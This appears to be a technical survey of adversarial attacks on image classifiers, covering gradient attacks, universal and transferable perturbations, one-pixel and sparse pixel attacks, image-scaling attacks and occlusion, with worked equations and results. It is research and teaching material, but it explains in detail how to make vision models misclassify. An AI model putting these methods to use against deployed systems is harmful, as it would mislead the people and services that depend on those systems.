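Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a way to find every point on a straight line between two pictures where a network switches from one linear piece to another. They applied it to small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using the line from a test picture to its FGSM version. This line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. For normally trained networks, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36, although in a quarter of cases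 it was 0.99 or less. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is false.

Their measurements rule out the literal version, in which a picture and its adversarial counterpart share one linear piece. The addition argument needs only a weaker condition, because FGSM works if most pixel changes still push the score the wrong way on average over the whole path, even if the strength of the push varies considerably. If the 250% difference is relative to the length of the starting gradient, later gradients are also on average at least one and a half times as long as the first, so the margin could fall faster than the linear estimate predicts. However, one gradient is not enough to find the worst change or to calculate how large it must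 be.

### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives the reason: in a linear model the best direction never changes, but in a non-linear one a single step may go in a direction that is not quite right. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point within the budget and then repeats

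xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any value that has gone too far back to the nearest permitted one. Under an L-infinity budget this means cutting each pixel's total change off at −e and e, and its brightness at 0 and 1. *AuxBlocks* (2019) prints the update with the gradient itself in place of its sign. The projection is the same in either case.

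A model with two pixels shows what the extra steps gain. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to the pixels, and let the margin be

0.40 + 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ − 2 · ReLU(0.5d₁ − d₂ − 0.04)

The ReLU is off at the original picture, so following the gradient means darkening both pixels. FGSM with e = 0.2 darkens them and leaves a margin of 0.08, so the model still gives the right answer. The table shows the steps of PGD with a step size of 0.1 and no random start.

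| | Change to pixel 1 | Change to pixel 2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| After step 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.28 |
| After step 2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.02 |
| After step 3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.07 |
| After step 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.12 |

The first step switches the ReLU on, which reverses the effect of pixel 1. From then on, PGD brightens that pixel, and the model gives the wrong answer after the second step. In the third step, pixel 2 would reach −0.3, but the projection returns it to −0.2.

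Experiments differ in the number and size of PGD steps. Ten steps of e/10 can just reach the edge of the budget e, while a hundred steps of e/25 can cross from one side of it to the other and back. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used PGD in adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures (a later section covers how much this helps). *AuxBlocks* reports the conjecture that no attack using only local gradients is stronger than PGD.

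PGD can fail against a model that is not robust if a defence makes the gradient vanish or turns it into noise. Its steps then miss harmful changes that exist nearby. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested several published ImageNet defences of this sort with Gaussian noise, which needs no gradient. None tolerated the noise better than an undefended network, so this test could have exposed the problem early.

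### From random errors to the nearest adversarial perturbation

Random noise can reveal a faulty defence. It can also show how far an image is from the boundary between the right class and a wrong one, because the error rate under random noise determines that distance if the boundary is flat.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the length r of the smallest adversarial perturbation with the length a change in a random direction needs to alter the classifier's answer. For an image with d values, the random change must be roughly √d times as long as r. If an attacker can combine only m randomly drawn directions, the factor is roughly √(d/m). An attacker with m equal to 1% of d therefore needs a change about ten times as long as r.

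They checked the second rule on four convolutional networks with 1,000 test pictures each. When the perturbations could use only a hundredth of the directions, the smallest successful ones were on average 4% to 10% longer than predicted. With a quarter of the directions, the prediction was almost exact. They also built a perturbation entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple.

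The proof for deep networks assumes that the boundary between each pair of neighbouring classes bends very little. The radius of its sharpest bend must be at least 5d/m times the distance from the picture to the boundary. For noise in a single random direction (m = 1) in an ImageNet picture, the radius must be more than 750,000 times that distance. Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries and judged them flat enough when m is about a thousandth of d. This supports the rule for partly chosen noise but does not confirm that the proof's condition holds for fully random noise.

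A model can have the many linear pieces that Sotoudeh and Thakur counted and still have flat boundaries. For example, the cube of a linear score has a slope that changes everywhere, but it is zero on the same flat surface as the score. Fawzi and colleagues require only that this surface be flat.

Ford and colleagues turned the comparison into a relation with the error rate. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around a picture causes errors at a rate μ below one half, and the boundary is flat, the nearest error lies at the Euclidean distance

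distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(μ) says how many standard deviations below the average a value must lie to be among the lowest share μ. The tabby satisfies it: noise of 0.2 gave an error rate of 6.7%, or 1.5 standard deviations, and the boundary is 0.30 away. The relation also assumes that noise never changes the correct answer and that no value is cut off at 0 or 1.

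For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the distance to the nearest error is 0.23, regardless of image size. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, lies 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far. By the same relation, small perturbations are hard to eliminate, because increasing the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.5 would require a model to lower its error rate under that noise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3.5 million.

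To test this on real networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate on each test picture, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted, and an adversarially trained MNIST network did not fit at all. Individual pictures also varied. For a photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to the boundary with "miniature poodle" was 0.246, and PGD found such an error at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The rate of one kind of error under noise therefore gives the distance to only one boundary, and another may be much closer.

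A second result in the same paper does not assume a flat boundary. For any model, if a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture are errors, then at least half of those noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and a flat boundary is the best case a model can achieve. The guarantee covers the noisy copies but not the clean picture, for which the evidence remains experimental. Still, it helps explain why small adversarial perturbations exist, because a model that sometimes fails under random noise must have errors close to at least half of the noisy pictures.

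### How a perturbation grows inside a transformer

The distance to the boundary does not show where in the network the answer changes. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) tracks perturbations through the 12 layers of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. The researchers altered each of 500 ImageNet pictures so that the network's final summary vector resembled that of a randomly chosen picture from another class. After each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the clean and altered pictures' vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated directions.

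In the first three layers, 80% to 100% of the patch vectors kept a similarity of at least 0.8 to those of the clean picture. They drifted further away through the next six layers. In the last three, the summary vector quickly stopped resembling the clean picture's and came to resemble the target's. This final match was guaranteed, because the attack continued until the final vectors matched. The more informative result is that the early features change very little and later layers amplify the change. In a VLM with such an image network, the language model would receive the amplified version.

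### One perturbation for many images

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for every picture. A linear model would not require this, because its weights are the same for every picture. The pattern that lowers the tabby's score by 0.4 also lowers every other cat's score by 0.4, except where pixel values are cut off at 0 or 1. It changes the classification only of tabbies, because it moves plain cats further onto the correct side.

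*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that deep networks have a similar weakness: a single small pattern changed a network's answer on most natural images. Formally, the attacker looks for a perturbation η with

‖η‖ ≤ ε and P(f(x + η) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

where f(x) is the model's answer, ε the budget and δ the share of pictures that may keep their answer. This counts changed answers, including cases in which the model was wrong before.

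The search, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes it, starts with no perturbation and goes through a collection of training pictures. For each picture that the current pattern does not yet fool, it finds the smallest further change that would, adds this to the pattern and shrinks the total back to the budget if necessary. It repeats this over several passes until the pattern fools the required share. The smallest further change comes from DeepFool, an attack that treats the boundary as flat, steps straight to it and repeats until the answer changes. Each step is

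r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

where f(x) now stands for the margin. For the tabby, r is −0.15, 0.15, −0.15 and 0.15, which reaches the boundary in one step.

The first paper on universal perturbations attributes their success to correlations between different parts of the decision boundary. If the smallest change that moves a picture out of its class points in a similar direction for many pictures, one pattern can mislead the model on all of them. The same search finds several quite different patterns that work, so there is more than one such direction.

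A noise pattern that works on many pictures is usually easier to see than one computed for a single picture. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) puts the distortion at about 4% of the image, which people can often just notice. But the attacker can prepare the pattern in advance and add it to pictures made later.

### Attacking a model from outside

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, which a company offering the model over the internet can keep private. An attacker can instead compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it also misleads the hidden model.

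Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer because networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights. They made adversarial digits with the maxout network and gave them to two other models. When both models erred, a linear classifier matched the maxout network's wrong answer in 84.6% of cases. A radial basis function network, which responds to how close an input is to stored examples and behaves much less linearly, matched it in 54.3%. With ten classes, both figures are well above chance, and the gap fits the idea that models share the linear part of what they learn.

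Transfer becomes harder when the two networks have different designs. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *TESSER*, computed perturbations on four vision transformers or hybrids and tried them on 11 networks not used in the attack. They ran ten PGD steps and limited the L-infinity change to 16/255, or about 0.06. They modified PGD in two main ways. One adjusts the gradient of each patch according to how strongly the transformer responds to it, to concentrate the change on meaningful parts of the picture. (The formula as printed strengthens the weaker patches instead, unless one of its constants is negative.) The other blurs the altered picture slightly before each gradient calculation, which discourages fine-grained noise that would mislead only the substitute network.

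The abstract reports attack success rates 10.9% higher on convolutional networks and 7.2% higher on transformers than the best earlier method achieved. Against convolutional networks with adversarial training, the success rate was 53.55%. Judging by their names, most of these networks seem to belong to a group released in 2017. Ford and colleagues noted that the ImageNet models from that group resist PGD only slightly better than ordinary ones. The result shows that perturbations can transfer between network designs, but it is therefore a poor guide to the strongest current defences. All four substitutes classified the 1,000 test pictures correctly before the attack, but the target networks did not have to, so a few of the "successes" may be ordinary mistakes.

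### Recognisable features in averaged perturbations

If different networks learn some of the same features, the perturbations computed from them should also have something in common. A single perturbation usually looks like coloured grain. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that this grain differs between networks and hides a common pattern, which averaging the perturbations would reveal.

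The study used 200 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of 20 classes, and 270 trained networks. For each picture and network, it computed untargeted perturbations for ten copies with slight Gaussian noise, then averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations per picture. It used three attacks: a basic iterative version of FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the least visible successful change. The averages showed outlines of the original objects. In a perturbation of a shark picture, for example, the shark was visible as a kind of photographic negative.

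Menn and colleagues call this the masking effect. In the simple case of the stripe detector, the harmful noise is a faint negative of the tabby's stripes, so adding it to the picture lowers the contrast of the feature the decision depends on.

To measure how recognisable the patterns were, Menn and colleagues showed each quarter of the 200 averaged perturbations from the iterative attack to 12 people. Participants picked the original picture's class from the 20 options in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% expected from guessing. The 80.7% excludes the best and worst participants in each group. For the other comparisons they used VGG-16, a convolutional network that had not contributed to the averages.

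| Attack | VGG-16 on perturbations from one network | VGG-16 on averaged perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% |

The averaged perturbations were also much more harmful. Menn and colleagues gave all perturbations the same size, 0.02 per value, and added them to the pictures. Four test networks classified an average of 81.8% of the clean pictures correctly. Iterative perturbations computed on a single ResNet-50 lowered this to 63.3%, and averaged ones lowered it to 13.2%. ResNet-50 was one of the four test networks, so the single-network perturbations probably reduced the accuracy of the other three by less than the 63.3% average suggests.

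These numbers support the idea that networks share a pattern, which would help explain why perturbations transfer between them. They don't show that the pattern dominates an ordinary perturbation. Averaging over 270 networks leaves a shared pattern at full strength but divides independent grain by √270, or about 16. A pattern that began with a sixteenth of the grain's strength would be as strong as the grain that remains after averaging. VGG-16 did no better than chance on single perturbations, and the people in the study weren't shown any. An attacker who has the target's weights may rely mostly on the part that averaging removes.

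A further experiment perturbed the object and its surroundings separately. With perturbations only inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. With perturbations only outside it, accuracy stayed between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background was the larger area. Menn and colleagues take this as evidence that recognisable features cause the loss of accuracy. But they counted everything inside the outline as recognisable, including grain, and Moayeri and colleagues found that even random noise usually does more harm on the object than on the background. The experiment therefore shows where perturbations are effective, but not which part of the pattern is responsible.

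When an attack aimed for a particular wrong class closely related to the original, the averaged perturbation added features of the target. A hen got a larger, redder comb when the target was "cock", and a Siamese cat got orange fur and stronger stripes when the target was "tiger". For distant pairs such as a car and a snake, the networks' perturbations had so little in common that averaging mostly cancelled them out.

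## Changing only a few pixels

The attacks described so far change almost every pixel slightly. An attacker with an L0 budget instead changes at most k pixels, each by as much as the image format allows. The altered pixels often show up as bright dots, but a person can still recognise the picture easily.

### Choosing positions and colours

The attacker has to choose k positions and a colour for each. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 9 trillion ways to pick five. Even if each chosen pixel can take only the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 1, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ combinations, far too many to try.

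FGSM and PGD avoid such a search by following the gradient, but the gradient is a poor guide to a full pixel change, because it can be very different by the time the pixel has gone from black to white. Suppose the margin depends on the change d to one grey pixel as

0.30 − 0.5d + 0.6d²

The margin's slope at d = 0 is −0.5. For a change of 0.01, the gradient predicts that the margin will fall by 0.005, and it actually falls by 0.00494. For a change of 1, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.5, enough to cause an error, but the margin rises by 0.1.

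*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a general limit on this error. If the gradient changes by at most K for each unit of change in the pixel's value, and the pixel has C channels, the prediction is off by at most K·C/2. In the example, K is 1.2 and C is 1, so the limit is 0.6, and the prediction for d = 1 is off by exactly that much.

The same paper compares the gradient's predictions with the true changes on pictures that had withstood nearly 1,000 steps of a search. For networks with ordinary training, the correlation between the two was −0.09 on CIFAR-10 and −0.21 on ImageNet, so the size of the gradient did not help find the next pixel. Its sign was a little more useful, since setting each channel to 0 or 1 according to the sign gave the most harmful of the eight extreme colours in 23% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 21% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance.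 These were the hard pictures, and the gradient helped more earlier in the search.

### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) reduces the budget to a single pixel (k = 1) and uses no gradients. The attacker sees only the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. Each candidate attack consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values.

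The search method, differential evolution, starts with 400 random candidates. In each round it produces 400 new ones by combining three existing candidates a, b and c:

new candidate = a + 0.5 · (b − c)

For example, let a be the pixel at (10, 12) with colour (200, 40, 90), b the pixel at (20, 8) with colour (250, 60, 30), and c the pixel at (14, 10) with colour (150, 100, 50). The new candidate is the pixel at (13, 11) with colour (250, 20, 80). This example uses b − c, as in the usual formula that the paper refers to, although the paper prints b + c. The search compares each new candidate with one old candidate and keeps the one that misleads the network more. While the candidates are scattered, their differences are large and the search makes big jumps. As they gather around a few promising pixels, the jumps shrink. The search stops after at most 100 rounds.

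Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks on two versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. They also tried a simpler search that changed random pixels to random colours and kept the best result.

| Network | Kaggle version, differential evolution | Kaggle version, random search | Original version, differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
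| VGG-16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The high rates in the first column made the attack famous, but they come from a set that the competition site Kaggle had modified. Some of its pictures were already blurred or rotated or had bad pixels, and the test included pictures that the networks had misclassified before the attack. On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only pictures that the network had classified correctly, and the rates were much lower. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) also counts only such pictures. On ImageNet, changing one pixel made AlexNet misclassify 16.04% of 150 pictures, but the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of only 22.91%.

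Changing a single pixel can cause an error, but the change in Su and colleagues' experiment was large, moving each colour channel by an average of 123 to 158 of the 255 brightness steps. Su and colleagues argue that their result weakens Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, in which many tiny changes add up. However, a large change in one place is a second way to lower the margin and does not contradict the explanation for tiny changes. An attacker can also change more pixels by a smaller amount. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes an attack that changes five pixels by an average of 19.39 steps per channel.

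### What 32 studies have tested

*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies published between October 2017 and February 2026. Researchers have tried other search methods, including some based on swarms and foraging bees, and have attacked classifiers of tissue samples, X-rays, traffic signs and facial expressions. Most studies used small images, such as those in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and older convolutional networks. Only four used highly diverse data, and only two came with complete code. The studies differ so much in their data, networks and definitions of success that Morshed and colleagues warn against ranking the attacks by their published success rates.

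None of the 32 measured whether the patches of a vision transformer protect it against one-pixel changes. One pixel supplies three of the 27 colour values that a convolutional filter three pixels wide multiplies, but only three of the 768 values in a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so using patches could dilute its effect. But the first attention layer can pass the altered patch's information to all the others. A chart in the review lists transformers among the designs that are less sensitive to single pixels, but this is an untested hypothesis.

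*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Song and Jung, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Song and Jung computed perturbations of roughly 10% of an image's pixels on a ResNet-50 and tried them on other networks. Established attacks misled the ResNet-50 on practically every picture. On five other convolutional networks, the most successful of these attacks had an average success rate of 20.3%, and on five transformers only 6.9%. The transformers' use of patches may have contributed to the difference, but transformers differ from the ResNet-50 in many other ways. The paper's general settings limit pixel changes to 10/255, so the changed pixels may not have been free to take any colour.

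### Random search over sets of pixels

An attacker who may change more pixels needs a search that can handle many at once. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) starts with k random pixels and gives each a random extreme colour. At every step, it restores some of them to their original colours and changes the same number of new pixels. It then runs the network on the result and keeps the swap only if the margin has fallen. The first swaps replace a large share of the pixels, and later ones replace progressively fewer. Like the one-pixel attack, Sparse-RS needs only the network's outputs.

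*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a small model to show why keeping only improvements helps. Suppose an attacker may change 20 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, 50 of the 1,024 are helpful, and the attack succeeds if at least 10 of the changed pixels are helpful ones. An attacker who draws a new random set each time has at most about a 1 in 70 million chance of success per draw. An attacker who swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average, because each helpful pixel found stays in the set.

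Croce and colleagues tested the Sparse-RS attack on two ImageNet networks with ordinary training, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The attack first changed 50 pixels per picture, about 0.1% of the 50,176 (224 by 224) in each. After at most 10,000 trials per picture, VGG-16 still classified 1.8% of the pictures correctly and ResNet-50 4.2%. With 150 changed pixels, the attack succeeded on every picture that VGG-16 had classified correctly, after a median of 25 trials.

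### Gradient steps on a mask

Sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD) instead uses the gradient throughout. Whether to change a pixel is a yes-or-no decision, which has no gradient, so the method gives every pixel a continuous score for how strongly it should belong to the changed set. It alternates between gradient steps on these scores and on the colours, and draws new scores when it stops making progress.

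sPGD moves on after every step, whether or not the margin has fallen. This works well where the gradient is informative, but a misleading gradient can carry the search away from a good solution. The method has two variants, which treat the gradient differently, and neither is better on every network. The usual test for few-pixel robustness, sparse-AutoAttack, therefore runs both variants as well as Sparse-RS and counts a picture as misclassified if any of the three succeeds.

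### The gradient proposes and the loss decides

The 2026 method, gradient-guided random search (GRS), combines the two approaches. Like Sparse-RS, it keeps a set of k changed pixels and tries swaps. It uses the gradient to predict how far each unchanged pixel would lower the margin if it took its best extreme colour, and how much each changed pixel currently contributes. It then draws pixels at random, with probability proportional to

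exp(z/T)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a prediction is better than average. For additions T is 4, so a pixel with z = 4 is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals T is 1, which would make it 55 times as likely. The method follows the predictions more closely for removals because they are more reliable there. On the ordinary ImageNet network, their rank correlation with the true effects was 0.43 for removals and −0.17 for additions.

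GRS runs the network on the new picture and accepts the swap only if the loss has improved, regardless of what the gradient predicted. Near the decision boundary, this loss is the margin. GRS avoids proposing the same pixel twice until it accepts a swap.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports tests on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a ResNet-18 and on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50. Both networks had ordinary training; networks trained against few-pixel attacks resist much longer, as a later section describes. The comparison also includes PGD₀, which takes PGD steps and then cuts the change back to k pixels, and GreedyPixel, which changes pixels one by one in a fixed order. The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

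| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | ImageNet, 20 pixels | ImageNet, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 61.1% | not tested | 42.2% |
| PGD₀ | 23.5% | not tested | 48.2% |
| sPGD, unprojected gradient | 18.6% | 42.7% | 21.9% |
| sPGD, projected gradient | 8.7% | 23.9% | 3.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| GRS | 6.0% | 17.2% | 3.3% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 5.7% | 17.6% | 2.6% |

GRS left 6.0% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified after changing 5 pixels, and 3.3% of the ImageNet pictures after changing 50. Sparse-AutoAttack was slightly stronger in both cases, but the differences of six pictures out of 2,000 and seven out of 1,000 are too small to show that either is better. Sparse-AutoAttack also consists of three attacks and needs up to 7/3 as much computation as GRS. Because some pictures withstood only one of the two, just 5.0% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.0% of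 the ImageNet pictures withstood both, so the true robust accuracy of these networks can be no higher than that.

Most of GRS's strength comes from checking each swap against the real loss. When it accepted every swap, as sPGD does, it left 17.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified instead of 6.0%, and 27.3% of the ImageNet pictures instead of 3.3%. The gradient contributed less, as a closely related version left 5.8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified with the gradient and 7.1% without it.

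### Image size and the choice of attack

The number of changed pixels is hard to interpret without the size of the image. One changed pixel was enough to mislead the four-pixel stripe detector. The 16-pixel version has a margin of 1.65, and changing one pixel can still lower it by at most 0.40, so the attacker must change five.

Fooling real networks also takes more changed pixels in larger pictures, but the number doesn't grow in proportion to the size. Changing ten pixels left only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified, while changing 20 left about 17% of the much larger ImageNet pictures correctly classified. Changing 50 caused nearly all the ImageNet pictures to be misclassified, although 50 pixels are a smaller share of an ImageNet picture than five are of a CIFAR-10 picture. The number of classes, which is 1,000 in ImageNet and ten in CIFAR-10, and the use of different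 networks could also have contributed to these differences.

A larger picture also makes the search harder. Su and colleagues used the same number of candidates on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, although the ImageNet pictures had 50 times as many positions to search. A more thorough search might therefore have found a harmful pixel in more than the 16.04% of pictures where theirs succeeded.

The choice of attack can matter even more. In the table above, the same CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 61.1% or 5.7%, depending on the attack. Testing it only with GreedyPixel would have made it look fairly robust. Settings also matter. PGD₀ with 50 changed pixels left an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust accuracy of 18.8% in Croce and colleagues' tests but 48.2% in the later comparison, which used different pictures and possibly different settings.

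The effect also depends on whether the limit is set in pixels or in colour values. When Croce and colleagues allowed changes to 50 colour values instead of 50 pixels, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 4.2% to 11.2%.

### Dead pixels and salt-and-pepper noise

Accidental changes can affect as many pixels as an attack, but they aren't chosen to cause errors. Salt-and-pepper noise that hits each pixel with a probability of 0.1% changes about 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, as many as GRS did. In the stripe detector with 16 pixels, an attacker can always cause an error by changing five pixels. If five randomly chosen pixels are each set to black or white at random, the detector errs in about 3% of cases, because all five must get the harmful value, which has a probability of 1 in 32, and their combined effect must be large enough. With four pixels and one random change, the error rate was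 37.5%, so the gap between accidental changes and attacks widens quickly as the picture grows.

Su and colleagues' random search gives a rough estimate of how often a random pixel change fools a real network. It fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.70% of the pictures, but the paper gives the number of tries per picture both as 100 and as 80,000. If all pictures were equally vulnerable, each random change would have had a 0.7% chance of success with 100 tries, or less than 1 in 100,000 with 80,000. Some pictures are certainly more vulnerable than others, so the true average is higher than these figures. The random changes also had random colours, whereas a dead pixel is always black.

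A dead pixel stays in the same place in every photograph, so it only does harm when that place matters. Resizing may also remove it before the picture reaches the network. A 12-megapixel photograph has about 240 pixels for every pixel of a 224 by 224 input. If the resizing step averages all 240, a dead pixel changes the result by at most 0.004. If it keeps only one of the 240, the dead pixel is usually dropped but occasionally kept at full strength. Morshed and colleagues point out that resizing, compression and noise removal can also undo a deliberate one-pixel change, and they consider the attack more a tool for studying networks than a practical threat.

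### Changing the pixels that resizing keeps

An attacker who knows which pixels the resizing step keeps can change only those. Pictures usually need resizing because networks accept only one input size. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) gives the examples of VGG-19, which takes 224 by 224 pixels, and InceptionV3, which takes 299 by 299. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, copies one original pixel for each pixel of the small picture and discards the rest. Bilinear scaling, another common method, takes a weighted average of up to four neighbouring pixels, which still leaves most of a large photograph unused.

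The attacker starts with a source picture S and a small target picture T of something else, and looks for a change Δ with

scale(S + Δ) ≈ T and S + Δ ≈ S

The first condition is about the picture the network receives, and the second is about the picture a person sees. If the software uses nearest-neighbour scaling, an attacker can turn a photograph of 12 million pixels into any chosen 224 by 224 input by changing only 50,176 pixels, or 0.4% of the photograph. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), an early paper on the attack, sets a weaker second condition, that the large picture must make sense to a person and show something different from the small one.

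For example, suppose a program shrinks a row of 16 grey pixels from the coat of a plain cat, all with the value 0.5, by keeping every fourth pixel. An attacker first sets the four pixels that the program will keep to 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3. The stripe detector then receives the same pixel values as for the tabby in the first section and classifies the row as "tabby" with a margin of 0.30, although 12 of the 16 original pixels are unchanged.

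*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) demonstrates this with a large photograph of a sloth. When the default resizing function of the TensorFlow software library shrank it to InceptionV3's input size, it became a picture of a shark. In *Adversarial RAW* (2022), a picture of a dog becomes one of a cat in the same way.

The attack needs no gradient and no access to the network. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), the attacker needs to know only the scaling method and the size of the small picture. The attack would work even on a network that withstood every adversarial perturbation, because the network would correctly recognise the shark in the resized picture. A robustness test that adds its perturbations after resizing cannot reveal this weakness.

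The same paper describes two remedies. One is to restore suspicious pixels from their neighbours before resizing. The other is area scaling, which gives every original pixel equal weight. In the 16-pixel example, area scaling averages each altered pixel with three grey ones, so the detector receives 0.575, 0.425, 0.525 and 0.45. The stripe feature is then 0.11 instead of 0.45, and the detector gives the correct answer, "plain".

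## Objects partly hidden from view

An occluder replaces regions of a picture, often thousands of neighbouring pixels. It removes evidence for the correct class and adds texture and edges that the model may use as evidence for a wrong class.

### Lost evidence and added texture

The 16-pixel stripe detector shows how the two harms add up. The tabby's stripes produce a feature value of 1.80 and a margin of 1.65. If a grey card with a uniform value of 0.5 hides the left half of the row, the detector's weights cancel out over the card. The card therefore contributes nothing, and the margin falls to 0.75, which is still enough for the answer "tabby".

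Now suppose a fence hides the same eight pixels, and its values alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. Each dark pixel falls on a positive weight and each bright one on a negative weight, so the fence contributes −1.20. The margin drops to −0.45, and the answer becomes "plain". The missing stripes account for 0.90 of the loss and the fence's texture for the other 1.20. (If the fence stood one pixel further along, it would raise the margin to 1.95, because the detector would take the fence for fur.)

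Testing a grey mask and a textured occluder of the same shape on the same pictures can separate the two harms here too. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) ran this test on Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 kinds of car. They hid up to 90% of the picture behind smooth random shapes filled with plain grey or with cut-outs of real vegetation, rubble or smoke. The classifier was DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer, fine-tuned on cars in full view.

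Textured occluders lowered accuracy more than grey ones that covered the same share of the object. Vegetation and rubble lowered it more than smoke, which has less fine detail. Maps of the regions that most influenced the classifier suggest why. With grey masks, these regions stayed on the visible parts of the car, but with vegetation and rubble they often moved to the occluder.

### Accuracy as a function of the hidden share

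Let a(h) be the model's accuracy when the occluder hides a share h of the picture. The area under this curve,

AUC = ∫ a(h) dh, from h = 0 to h = 1

is the average accuracy over all levels from nothing hidden to everything hidden. With measurements at equally spaced levels, one averages each pair of neighbouring accuracies and then averages the results. Dividing the AUC by the clean accuracy a(0) gives the normalised area, or NAUC. The table works through two invented models.

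| Hidden share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | AUC | NAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 55% | 61% |
| Model B | 60% | 56% | 46% | 28% | 10% | 41% | 69% |

For model A, the averages of neighbouring levels are 85%, 70%, 45% and 20%, and their mean is 55%. Model B is never more accurate than model A, but it has the higher NAUC because its accuracy was lower to start with. A model that guessed at random at every level would have a NAUC of 100%.

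Papers also define the hidden share differently. OASIC uses the share of the whole picture that is covered, so an occluder with 30% cover might hide the car completely or miss it. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a test for models that control robots, compares the visible area of the target object with its full area. It also distinguishes between hiding the object the robot must handle, the place where the object must go, and both.

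### Painting the occluder grey

If the occluder's texture causes much of the harm, painting over it should help even though this cannot restore the hidden parts. Gijzen and colleagues propose a method that does this without knowing the type of occluder in advance. It starts with AnomalyDINO, an existing technique for finding visual irregularities, which compares the picture with one clean reference photograph per class and scores each pixel from 0 to 1 for how unusual it looks.

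A threshold then divides the pixels into visible and hidden ones. The method chooses it separately for each picture, so as to maximise

w₀ · w₁ · (m₀ − m₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels below and above the threshold, and m₀ and m₁ are their average scores. Pixels above the threshold become mid-grey. The average score over the whole picture serves as an estimate of the hidden share, and the method uses it to choose among 11 classifiers. Each of these had practised on grey masks up to a different maximum cover, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. (A later section discusses occlusion in training.)

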